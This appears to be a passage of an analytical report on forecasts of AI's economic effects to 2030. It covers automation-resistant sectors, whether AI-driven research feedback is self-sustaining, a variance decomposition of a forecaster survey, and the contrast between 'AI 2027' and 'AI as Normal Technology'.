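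Sceptics read these figures as proof of friction. Optimists answer that they never predicted large effects by 2026 and that the rate of change matters more than the level. The executives' expectations fall between these two views. On average, they expect AI to raise their firm's productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year, which is within the OECD's range. They expect output to rise by only 0.8%, which suggests that some of the productivity gain will come from employing fewer people.

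### Sectors that resist automation

Fast adoption in some sectors may still leave total growth low. The economist William Baumol observed that sectors with slow productivity growth, such as health care and education, take up a growing share of the economy, because people keep wanting their services while everything else becomes cheaper. OECD economists subtract an effect of this kind from their estimates.

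AI's effect on total output depends on how much work resists automation. Suppose that people want all goods and services in fixed proportions and that workers can move freely between sectors. If a share *s* of today's work resists automation and AI makes the rest *m* times as productive, total output becomes 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*m*) times as large.

| Work that resists | Output if the rest becomes twice as productive | Ten times as productive | Free |
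|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 20% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

The 80% and 60% correspond to Acemoglu's and Penn Wharton's figures for exposure. If AI cannot do 80% of work, it can raise output by at most a quarter, however good it becomes at the remaining 20%. Over four years, that caps AI's contribution to growth at 5.7% a year. Resistant sectors can thus rule out 30% growth by 2030, but this cap is still several times higher than any mainstream forecast. Those forecasts are low mainly because they assume small cost savings and slow adoption.

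The weak point of this argument is its assumption of fixed proportions. If people replace some classroom hours with an AI tutor, spending shifts to the automated service and the ceiling rises. Korinek and Suh get fast growth without relying on such substitution. They also assume that tasks complement one another, but in their AGI scenarios every task can eventually be automated. If Baumol's effect is weak for AI, the share of spending that goes to health care and education should stop growing as AI spreads.

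### Research done by AI

Acemoglu's formula covers savings on existing tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he dismisses AI's effect on research in a single sentence, although making research more computing-intensive could by itself double productivity growth. If AI speeds up the discovery of new ideas, growth can stay higher for as long as the speedup lasts.

Economists describe research with an idea-production equation. In the version by the economist Charles Jones, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI,

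yearly improvement in technology = L^λ × A^(1−β),

where A is the level of technology and L is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth = L^λ / A^β.

If β is positive and effort stays the same, growth slows as technology advances, so effort has to keep rising to hold growth constant. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors have found this pattern. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can still speed up, even while each improvement takes more work, if enough people work in parallel and share their results.

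AI adds a feedback, because better technology now raises research effort. Suppose effort rises in proportion to A^k. Growth is then proportional to A^(λk − β), and it accelerates by itself if λk is greater than β, or

(λ/β) × k > 1.

The condition applies to acceleration without additional people or computing power from outside. AI can improve quickly without meeting it, because the computing power used to train AI systems has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that growth alone produces large gains.

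Growth might depend heavily on whether AI works independently. In a RAND model, an economy that uses AI agents grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster between 2025 and 2045 than one that limits AI to tools for people. RAND's researchers present this as a stylised scenario, not a prediction.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues quantified the condition in September 2026. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. They needed three quantities.

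- **The return to research (λ/β).** Algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to train a system of a given capability, has roughly tripled each year. So have the staff and computing power that go into research. The ratio of the two growth rates is about 1.
- **The response of capability to better algorithms.** Each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index.
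- **The response of research to capability.** This is how much more research gets done for each extra point on the index, and there is almost no direct evidence on it.

k is the product of the last two, so the feedback sustains itself if one point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, they compare two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the recent Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, which works out to 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% a point. The product in the condition is therefore about 0.6, but it needs to exceed 1. To reach that threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly ten- to twelvefold.

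Cunningham and colleagues think even the 9% is too high, because the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate and engineers' work is only one part of research. Using the twofold gain at the upper end of METR's survey lowers the figure to 4.4%.

The conclusion depends heavily on the return to research, though. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would make the return ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%. The 9% would then be enough, but the 4.4% still would not. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort achieves less than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. "Not yet, but possibly soon" is a fair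 reading, and Cunningham and colleagues expect research to become more responsive to capability. When Anthropic compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for models released in 2025.

### Compute, experiments and physical work

The feedback can also weaken after it begins. If AI researchers have ideas faster than anyone can test them, they will have to wait for computing power. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. It is unknown whether more thinking can replace experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite only one attempt to estimate this, which was inconclusive.

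AI is also likely to improve some parts of its own training more than others. If training consists of two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI eliminates the compute needed for one of them, the total falls by half and then stops falling. This would produce a growth spurt followed by a return to the old pace. Resistant sectors limit growth in the wider economy in the same way. Some algorithmic improvements also help only in larger training runs, so developers may need more chips to benefit from them.

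More chips require buildings and electricity. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Research outside computing also depends on laboratories and patients. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, cut work that once took months down to hours, but AI Frontiers finds that drug approval times have not shortened and patents per researcher have not clearly risen.

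The main reply to these objections is that successful AI brings in money to buy more computing power. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and investors provide further funding. This second feedback can relieve a shortage of chips, but it works more slowly than the feedback through software because factories and power lines take time to build.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress might not show up in GDP by 2030. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad ones that most jobs require. AI could accelerate in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but advance much more slowly in messier work. A forecaster could therefore predict the acceleration in AI research correctly and still be wrong about economic growth.

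If the sceptics are wrong about the feedback, research output should start to follow computing power instead of the number of researchers, and each new model should raise research productivity by more than the last. If the optimists are wrong, algorithmic progress should slow down whenever companies stop adding staff and chips. Companies are still adding both, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI doing research. They found no data on the last of these.

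## Measuring how much each assumption contributes to the disagreement

Two forecasters can find out which of their assumptions separates them by exchanging inputs and recalculating. Each needs only three numbers: the chance of rapid AI progress (p), growth if it happens and growth if it doesn't. Then

expected growth = p × growth with rapid progress + (1 − p) × growth without it.

### Exchanging one input at a time

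| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth with it | Growth without it | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 6% | 2% | 3.6% |
| B | 10% | 3% | 2% | 2.1% |

The gap is 1.5 percentage points. If B adopts A's 40% probability and changes nothing else, B's expected growth rises to 0.40 × 3 + 0.60 × 2 = 2.4%. If B instead adopts only A's 6% growth rate, the result is 0.10 × 6 + 0.90 × 2, which is also 2.4%. Either change alone closes 0.3 points of the gap. Making both closes all of it, so the remaining 0.9 points come from changing the two inputs together.

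This happens because each forecast multiplies the chance of rapid progress by the growth it would bring. Rapid progress adds 0.40 × 4 = 1.6 points to A's forecast and 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 points to B's. Raising only the chance hardly changes B's forecast because B expects little growth from rapid progress, and raising only the growth hardly changes it because B thinks rapid progress is unlikely.

The result is different starting from A. If A adopts B's 10%, A's expected growth falls to 2.4%, which closes 1.2 points of the gap. Adopting B's 3% has the same effect. A reader could therefore correctly say that beliefs about AI progress explain either 20% or 80% of this disagreement. Averaging over the two directions gives each input half of the gap. It is safer to swap the inputs in both directions, and to attribute the disagreement to a single input only if it closes most of the gap each time.

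### What the five groups forecast

Exchanging inputs pair by pair is impractical with dozens of forecasters. Karger and colleagues instead applied a statistical method to survey answers from 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. They usually combine the AI company staff and the policy researchers into a group of 52 "AI experts". The survey took eight hours on average.

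Respondents gave probabilities for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, which describe AI at the end of 2030. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are today.

- **Slow.** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, does half of the freelance software jobs that take an expert a day, and can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate.** Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
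- **Rapid.** AI compresses years of research into months or days and outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents. Robots can help in any home or factory.

Respondents then forecast growth and the labour force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), unconditionally and for each scenario. The table shows the median unconditional forecast before each slash and the median forecast for the rapid scenario after it.

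| Group | Median chance of rapid | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, start of 2030 | Participation, start of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 2.5 / 3.3% | 2.5 / 3.5% | 61.0 / 59.1% | 58.3 / 55.0% |
| AI experts | 15% | 2.5 / 3.7% | 3.0 / 5.3% | 61.1 / 60.0% | 60.0 / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 2.5 / 3.7% | 2.5 / 4.0% | 62.0 / 59.0% | 58.2 / 54.6% |
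| General public | 19% | 2.4 / 3.5% | 2.8 / 4.5% | 62.0 / 60.6% | 60.0 / 57.7% |

The unconditional growth forecasts to 2030 are slightly higher than most others. Eight of nine official and private forecasts for the same period lie between 1.9% and 2.1%. The groups' growth forecasts differ most for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, where the AI experts' median is 1.8 percentage points above the economists'. No group's median is close to the 30% growth that some people in the AI industry discuss.

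Labour force participation was 62.6% in January 2025. The economists expect it to fall to 61.5% by 2030 even in the slow scenario, mainly because the population is ageing, and roughly two points further in the rapid scenario. By 2050 the difference between the two scenarios is 4.2 points, or about 11 million people at today's population, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million.

### Splitting the variance

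Group medians don't show which assumptions separate individual forecasters. To identify those assumptions, Karger and colleagues used variance (the average squared distance from the mean) because it can be split into parts that add up to the total.

We can draw a growth figure at random by picking a forecaster, then a scenario according to her probabilities, then a growth rate from her forecast for that scenario. Repeated draws will differ for four reasons, which we can illustrate with forecasters A and B. We assume that each forecaster's growth forecast within a given scenario has a standard deviation of one point.

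1. **Uncertainty about growth within a scenario.** This contributes 1² = 1.00.
2. **Disagreement about growth within a scenario.** A and B agree about growth without rapid progress, but with it A expects 6% and B expects 3%. Four-fifths of the rapid draws come from A, who thinks the scenario four times as likely, so the pooled expectation is 5.4%. The variance around it is 0.8 × 0.6² + 0.2 × 2.4² = 1.44. A quarter of all draws are rapid, so the contribution is 0.36.
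3. **Uncertainty about which scenario will happen.** Pooled growth is 5.4% with rapid progress and 2% without, a difference of 3.4 points. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a chance p contributes p(1 − p) × 3.4². That is 2.77 for A and 1.04 for B, or 1.91 on average.
4. **Disagreement about the scenario's chance.** The two probabilities lie 15 points either side of their average of 25%, which contributes 0.15² × 3.4² = 0.26.

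The total is 3.53. In general, if Y is growth, R is the scenario and I is the forecaster, the four parts in the same order are

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I]).

The survey asked for 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles only for the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each economist's growth percentiles, then used that economist's probability of rapid progress to calculate the implied growth forecast without rapid progress. This calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios into one.

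| Source of variance | A and B | Economists, growth in 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 28% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 10% | 16.1% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 54% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the scenario's chance | 7% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in the economists' forecasts is uncertainty that each economist would have even if all the others agreed with her. To find the source of disagreement, Karger and colleagues set both kinds of uncertainty aside and compare the 16.1% with the 0.3%. They conclude that the economists' growth forecasts differ mainly because the economists disagree about what AI will do to the economy. The economists also disagree substantially about how far AI will advance, but that adds little to the spread in their growth forecasts.

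The ratio of more than fifty to one compares variances, which square every difference, so the gap is smaller when expressed in growth rates. The total standard deviation is 1.49 percentage points. Disagreement about growth within a scenario has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, and disagreement about the chance of rapid progress has one of less than 0.1.

The other groups show the same pattern. For growth to 2030, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 14.3% of the variance among AI experts and 10.8% among superforecasters, while disagreement about the chance of rapid progress accounts for 0.5% in both groups. For economists' forecasts of participation in 2030, the shares are 11.6% and 0.2%, respectively.

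The method does not always produce this result. Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, while the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. In this example, disagreement about the chance of rapid progress accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within scenarios accounts for only 3%.

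### Why the share for AI progress is so small

The 0.3% depends on how much the economists' probabilities differ and how much faster they expect the economy to grow with rapid progress. The probabilities do differ, with the middle half between 6.7% and 20%. But the median growth forecast is only about one percentage point higher with rapid progress (3.3%) than without it (about 2.3%).

The growth gap is so small that disagreement about AI progress could explain only a small share of the total variance, however divided the economists were. Even if 14% of them had been certain of rapid progress and the rest certain that it wouldn't happen, with the same growth gap, this disagreement would account for only the variance between scenarios. That is 5.1% of the total, less than a third of 16.1%. The conclusion therefore depends on the economists' belief that even very capable AI will have a modest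 effect on growth by 2030.

Only 5.6 of the 16.1 percentage points come from the rapid scenario, according to the appendix. The other 10.5 come from the merged slow and moderate scenarios. The abstract attributes the disagreement to beliefs about the effects of "highly capable AI systems", but some of those 10.5 points must be ordinary disagreement about trade, ageing and productivity, which economists would have had without AI. The 5.6% is the better measure of disagreement about the effects of very capable AI, and it is still much larger than 0.3%. It is also large for a scenario with only a 14% chance, because economists' expected growth rates vary more there, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points compared with 0.5 in the merged scenario.

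Other results in the paper are consistent with a weak link between beliefs about AI and growth forecasts. Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-median chance expected only slightly higher growth than the others. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its standing panel a shorter version of the survey. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but the median growth forecast was again 2.5%. This comparison is weak evidence because the two samples contain different people. Also, with a growth gap of one percentage point between scenarios, ten extra points of probability should add only 0.1 points to expected growth, which is easy to miss when people give round numbers.

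### Disagreement about AI that the method could miss

Each scenario combines research, coding and robotics, so two economists can both assume "rapid" progress but picture different AI capabilities. One might imagine AI that barely passes the threshold, and the other AI far beyond it. Their growth forecasts would then differ because of AI, but the calculation would count the difference as disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this and think the effect is small. Respondents whose written reasons departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The conclusion would reverse only if about half of the 16.1% were disagreement about AI, which seems more than this effect could explain.

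Merging the slow and moderate scenarios hides disagreement that we can roughly estimate. The middle half of the economists put the chance of the slow scenario anywhere from 16.8% to 60.0%, a much wider range than for the rapid one. The median growth forecasts are 2.0% for slow progress and 2.6% for moderate progress, so moving 43 percentage points of probability from slow to moderate adds about 0.26 points to expected growth. Moving 13 points to rapid adds only about 0.13. The analysis therefore leaves out roughly twice as much disagreement about AI as it includes. Counting both would triple the difference in expected growth and multiply its share of the variance by nine, to about 3% instead of the published 0.3%, but it would not change the ranking.

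Some answers had to be removed because the respondent's unconditional range was too narrow to fit their own scenario forecasts. The main text reports removing 11–21% of economists' answers, depending on the question, but the appendix table gives 6–16%, with 7% for growth to 2030.

The rule Karger and colleagues used to drop economists tends to remove those whose forecasts depend most on AI progress. Forecaster A's 40% chance of growth four points higher produces a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6) × 4 = 1.96 points, even if A has no other doubts. A's 80% interval must therefore be at least five points wide, but the typical economist's was three. If A had given a typical interval, the rule would have removed A. By the same calculation, the minimum width for B is less than one point, so B would probably have stayed. The rule affects only four or five economists for growth to 2030, though a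 few extreme forecasts can change a variance noticeably.

The removals are a bigger problem in the general public's results, where they reach 38% for growth to 2030. *Groupthink*, a blog post that a linguist drafted with AI assistance, argues that removing incoherent answers selects for statistical literacy. It points out that the survey asked ordinary people to guess what an imagined panel of experts, or sometimes the panel's median member, would conclude, and paid them less than a third of what it paid economists. This is one reader's opinion, but the high removal rate supports it, and the public's results deserve less weight than the economists'.

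*Groupthink* also objects that the slow scenario is too optimistic. If some respondents expected AI to stall, no scenario described their view, and their forecasts for "slow" may be about a different world from everyone else's.

The survey's interface may have narrowed the growth gap. It displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have stayed too close to those figures. If so, they would have given similar growth rates for every scenario, which makes the chance of rapid progress look unimportant. But for disagreement about AI progress to match the 16.1%, the gap would have to be about seven times as wide, which would require growth of about 9% in the rapid scenario. The display alone is unlikely to have kept economists from forecasting growth that high.

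*FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), by a superforecaster who took part in the survey, criticizes it mainly on the later period. It agrees with the paper in finding it plausible that disagreement with the median participant about 2030 is mostly over how fast AI spreads through the economy, but it sees two problems for 2050.

The scenarios end in 2030, so they don't specify what AI can do in 2050. The author expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s in both the moderate and the rapid scenario, only a couple of years apart. Others may have assumed that progress stops soon after 2030. The decomposition counts such differences as disagreement about the economy because they occur within a scenario. This may help explain why disagreement within scenarios rises from 11.6% of the variance in economists' participation forecasts for 2030 to 39.7% for 2050.

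The author also doubts that capability and adoption can be separated over longer periods. Very capable AI could run new companies that replace those slow to adopt it, so a belief about adoption would partly be a belief about capability. This is a good reason not to apply the paper's conclusion to 2050, but it matters less for 2030, since new companies would need time to grow large enough to affect GDP.

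### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

Karger and colleagues say their result contradicts Cunningham, whom they quote as writing, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks future progress in AI capabilities matters more than today's economic impact, the speed of adoption or how easily AI services can replace human ones.

He reached this conclusion by comparing published forecasts from different communities, whereas the survey measures differences among people within a group. The two conclusions would conflict only if forecasts diverged for the same reasons in both cases.

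We can also swap inputs between published forecasts. Korinek and Suh's model gives 18% growth when AI can do every task and about 2% when some tasks always need people. Changing only the assumption about which tasks AI can do therefore removes almost all of the gap between their 18% and the growth of just over 2% that Acemoglu's estimate implies. This strongly supports Cunningham's view.

As with A and B, the answer depends on the starting point, and starting from Acemoglu's formula gives weaker support. Even if AI did all human work for free, his formula would add only about 9 points a year over ten years, which closes a little over half of the gap. That calculation also assumes that every firm adopts AI, which is an assumption about the economy. Most of the remaining gap comes from how quickly an automated economy can accumulate machines, which Korinek and Suh's model includes and Acemoglu's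 formula does not.

Cunningham's choice of published forecasts also favours his conclusion. Several estimates in his table, including those from the IMF and the European Central Bank, use Acemoglu's framework. Forecasts that share a formula can differ only in their inputs, so they cannot reveal much disagreement about how the economy works. Karger and colleagues accept that the sceptical and optimistic economists in this literature partly agree on the theory and apply it to different AI scenarios.

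The survey is a more direct test because all respondents made forecasts under the same assumption about AI progress. If economists differed from Korinek and Suh only in their expectations about AI, their forecasts should have moved towards 18% once they assumed that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median forecast for the late 2040s was 3.5% among economists and 5.3% among AI experts. Part of the gap from 18% may arise because the survey's scenario covers only "most" tasks, while growth in Korinek and Suh's model takes off only when machines can do everything. Doubts about AI progress after 2030 may explain another part. Still, these forecasts are hard to explain unless many respondents also disagree with Korinek and Suh about the economics.

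Both conclusions can be right for the forecasters they describe, because how much a belief about AI matters depends on how much extra growth the forecaster expects from AI. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 10% to 40% adds 0.3 points to expected growth if rapid progress would add one point, which is roughly the economists' figure. If it would add 16 points, as the published extremes imply, the same change adds 4.8 points. The expected date of full automation therefore matters a great deal among people who think it would cause explosive growth, but little among people who expect 3% or 4% growth even with very capable AI.

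The survey contains few people of the first kind. According to *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts*, the organisers listed 2,209 AI industry professionals before removing duplicates, but only 30 took part. The paper suggests that those who expected the least from AI may have been the most willing to take time away from their work. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% in the pooled distributions so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the variance. The cap is reasonable for describing the typical respondent, but it shrinks the forecasts that make Cunningham's range so wide.

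Two people who want to settle a disagreement like this should therefore compare their growth forecasts for a world with rapid AI progress before they argue about whether it will happen. For example, the superforecaster who wrote *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* gave rapid progress a 49% chance and moderate progress 48% in FRI's February survey, and forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. In the main survey, the superforecasters' average chance of rapid progress was 12.6%. If they adopted the writer's probabilities but kept their own median growth forecasts of 2.2%, 2.6% and 3.7% for the three scenarios, their expected growth to 2030 would rise from about 2.6% to 3.1%. Even if they became certain of rapid progress, their median forecast for the late 2040s would be 4.0%, still 28 points below the writer's.

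## Choosing which past to compare with: earlier technologies or recent AI trends

Two people can assume the same rapid AI progress and still expect very different growth, partly because they compare AI with different parts of the past. The past cases a forecaster treats as comparable are her reference class, and she uses them to make a starting forecast before looking at new evidence.

A forecaster who looks at earlier technologies would note that electricity took about 40 years to spread through the economy and computers about 20, while the end of 2030 comes only eight years after ChatGPT's release. Someone extrapolating from recent AI trends might start instead with METR's time horizons, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Four more years at that rate would make the tasks AI can complete 2^(48/7) ≈ 116 times as long. With Kokotajlo's four-month doubling time, they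 would be 2^12 = 4,096 times as long.

The two best-known forecasts of this kind appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors, extends recent AI trends to a world in which AI overtakes the best humans at nearly everything in 2027. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet. In slides of the same title for the World Bank, Narayanan says AI will transform society "over decades".

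### The argument of *AI 2027*

The scenario depends on four steps.

1. Training compute, benchmark scores and the length of tasks AI can complete keep growing as they have in recent years.
2. The tasks become long enough to cover most of the work in AI research. Sarma and colleagues calculate that AI agents could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s if time horizons double every seven months, and by late 2026 or early 2027 if the faster recent trend persists.
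3. AI then improves AI faster than people could. Superhuman AI researchers watch every training experiment and stop the failing ones early, which frees computing power for the better ones.
4. The resulting systems can do almost any other job, and people quickly give them more autonomy.

The third step is the weakest. The first two extend measured trends, but no research field has had its own products take over its research, so from that point the scenario relies on a theory of acceleration without support from the reference class. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. Sarma and colleagues add that AI companies may need increasing automation just to maintain the current pace, so a rising share of automated research would not prove that progress is about to speed up.

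The best support for the third step is a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. In the model, even modest early automation leads to large acceleration if AI eventually does most of the intellectual work in research. But the result depends mainly on how quickly and completely AI can replace researchers, which is what the two sides dispute. According to Sarma and colleagues, nobody has systematically replicated the model.

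### The argument of *AI as Normal Technology*

*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, explains the central idea by comparing two AI systems. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after playing against itself for three hours. Self-driving cars have taken two decades because each improvement depends on lessons from real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work is more like driving than chess.

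"AI as Normal Technology" divides technological change into four stages: inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use them, and changing organisations and laws to suit. Developers need feedback from the later stages to improve the earlier ones, so the slow stages hold back the fast ones. Much of what an AI system would have to learn, such as how a particular company does things, is secret or has never been written down.

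In this view, test results are a poor measure of AI progress. The bar exam, for example, mostly tests recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that greater intelligence would not remove these limits, because most of them lie outside the AI system. They also doubt that AI can far surpass people at many real-world tasks. For example, they think trained people already forecast elections almost as accurately as possible.

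The claim that better AI cannot shorten the delays is the weakest part of this argument. Factory owners had to reorganise their factories around electric motors, but a capable AI system might adapt itself to the firm. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison. When machines replaced muscle power, people could still work with their brains, but it is unclear what they would turn to if machines replaced brain power too.

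This weakness matters less for 2030 than for 2045. Even if AI can eventually remove the obstacles to its own use, it would have to do so within about four years to change the 2030 forecast much.

The two sides also interpret the same adoption figures differently. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and a popular chart compares this with the early growth of Instagram, Spotify and Netflix. In their guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, published later in 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan call the comparison misleading because social networks are of little use until other people join, Spotify was initially invitation-only, and Netflix required a subscription. They add that almost a year after ChatGPT got its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day.

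A comparison with personal computers (PCs) has the same problem. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for PCs within three years. But PCs were expensive, and in August 2024 workers used generative AI for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. AI has spread faster than PCs when measured by number of users, but perhaps more slowly when measured by hours of use.

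### What the two groups agree on

In July 2025, members of both groups attended a two-day workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. In November, the groups published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with eleven points of agreement, several of them directly relevant to forecasts for 2030.

- AI will be a normal technology, spreading gradually, until someone develops "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper.
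- If companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, its effects will not be normal at all.
- AI will probably match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably on an ordinary website.
- In early 2029 the world will probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs.
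- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

The other points concern safety and policy. For instance, both groups want independent audits of AI companies and want governments to watch for rapid, secret AI progress.

| Still in dispute | Authors of *AI 2027* | Authors of *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| How strong AGI could arise | From research inside AI companies | Only through long feedback from real-world use |
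| What benchmarks show | Some are good evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | High scores don't mean that the real work is easy to automate |
| AI that improves itself | Leads to rapid gains in capability | Runs into outside limits, such as a lack of real-world data |
| Unreliability at everyday tasks | Probably solved within ten years | Likely to last much longer |

The year in the title *AI 2027* was earlier than its authors' median forecasts. When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2028, and Thomas Larsen's and Lifland's were both 2031. By the time of the joint statement, their medians were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. The two groups should therefore give similar median forecasts for growth up to 2029. They disagree mainly about how likely a much faster change is shortly before or after 2030.

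Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless think a middle position is hard to find. Their guide describes the two views as coherent but based on different ideas of how technology affects society, so combining parts of each may lead to contradictions. If they are wrong, they expect to be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly. *AI 2027* presses them to describe 2035 or 2045, but they think such scenarios are useful only to people who already expect a sudden transformation. They also consider their own view moderate, since it compares AI with electricity.

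The guide says that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis, because AI's effects will be slow even if its capabilities advance rapidly. This is hard to reconcile with the joint statement, in which they accept that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. Their forecast does depend on capabilities, because it assumes that nobody can develop strong AGI in a laboratory. That assumption is least secure in programming and mathematics, where AI can practise without real-world feedback.

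### Other accounts of the disagreement

Sarma and colleagues divide views on AGI into three groups. "Scaling maximalists" expect AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s, mainly from more computing power and AI-assisted research. *AI 2027* is an example of this view. "Paradigm shift advocates" think that current methods need important additions. The more optimistic of them expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, and the more sceptical in the 2050s or later. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, a paradigm shift advocate, argues that language models lack a model of the world and cannot plan.

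"Economic skeptics" expect AI to transform the economy in the 2040s or later, whatever they think about the technology. Someone can therefore expect AGI in 2029 and economic transformation in 2045 without contradiction. She would forecast AI's capabilities from recent AI trends and its economic effects from those of earlier technologies.

*Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), argues that the dispute is really about the history of technology. It claims that every forecast of AI's long-term effects assumes answers to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether progress will speed up, stay steady or stall. Fisher and Severini think science cannot prove the answers.

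They illustrate the problem with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's predictions. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in these data, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve that will level off. A quantity *y* on an S-curve with ceiling *K* grows at the rate

*r* × (1 − *y*/*K*),

where *r* is its early growth rate. At a tenth of the ceiling it still grows at 90% of the early rate, so a forecaster could easily miss the slowdown. If the early doubling time is seven months, it reaches half the ceiling only 22 months later, and its growth rate is then half the early one. A trend that looks exponential in 2026 could therefore flatten well before 2030. Kurzweil's answer is that a new technology starts its own S-curve whenever an old one levels off, so overall progress remains exponential.

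Forecasts have failed both by extending past growth and by expecting growth to level off. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal output, predicted that technological progress would resemble a "straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%. Internet use in the United States is now about 92%.

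Evidence can settle more about the pace of progress than Fisher and Severini allow, at least for forecasts of 2030. They cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), which suggests that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to grow by 5.5% a year to keep progress constant. If AI makes effective research effort grow much faster than that, progress should speed up, and forecasters can look for both changes in the data.

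*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides direct evidence on what divides the two sides. The study used language models to break the arguments about AI in 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast into separate premises, including unstated ones. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments to identify "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled everything else.

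| Root disagreements about | AI and jobs | AI as a threat to human survival |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen | 47.8% | 25.7% |
| What causes what | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| Current facts | 7.5% | 19.0% |
| Values | 6.7% | 11.1% |

The small remaining shares are disagreements about definitions. In the debate about jobs, claims about current facts made up about a third of the premises but only 7.5% of the root disagreements. Koçak and colleagues summarise this debate as "continuity versus rupture". Optimists point out that earlier technologies created new jobs to replace the old ones. Some pessimists answer that this won't happen again because AI can take over thinking itself, while others mainly expect the gains to go to a few people.

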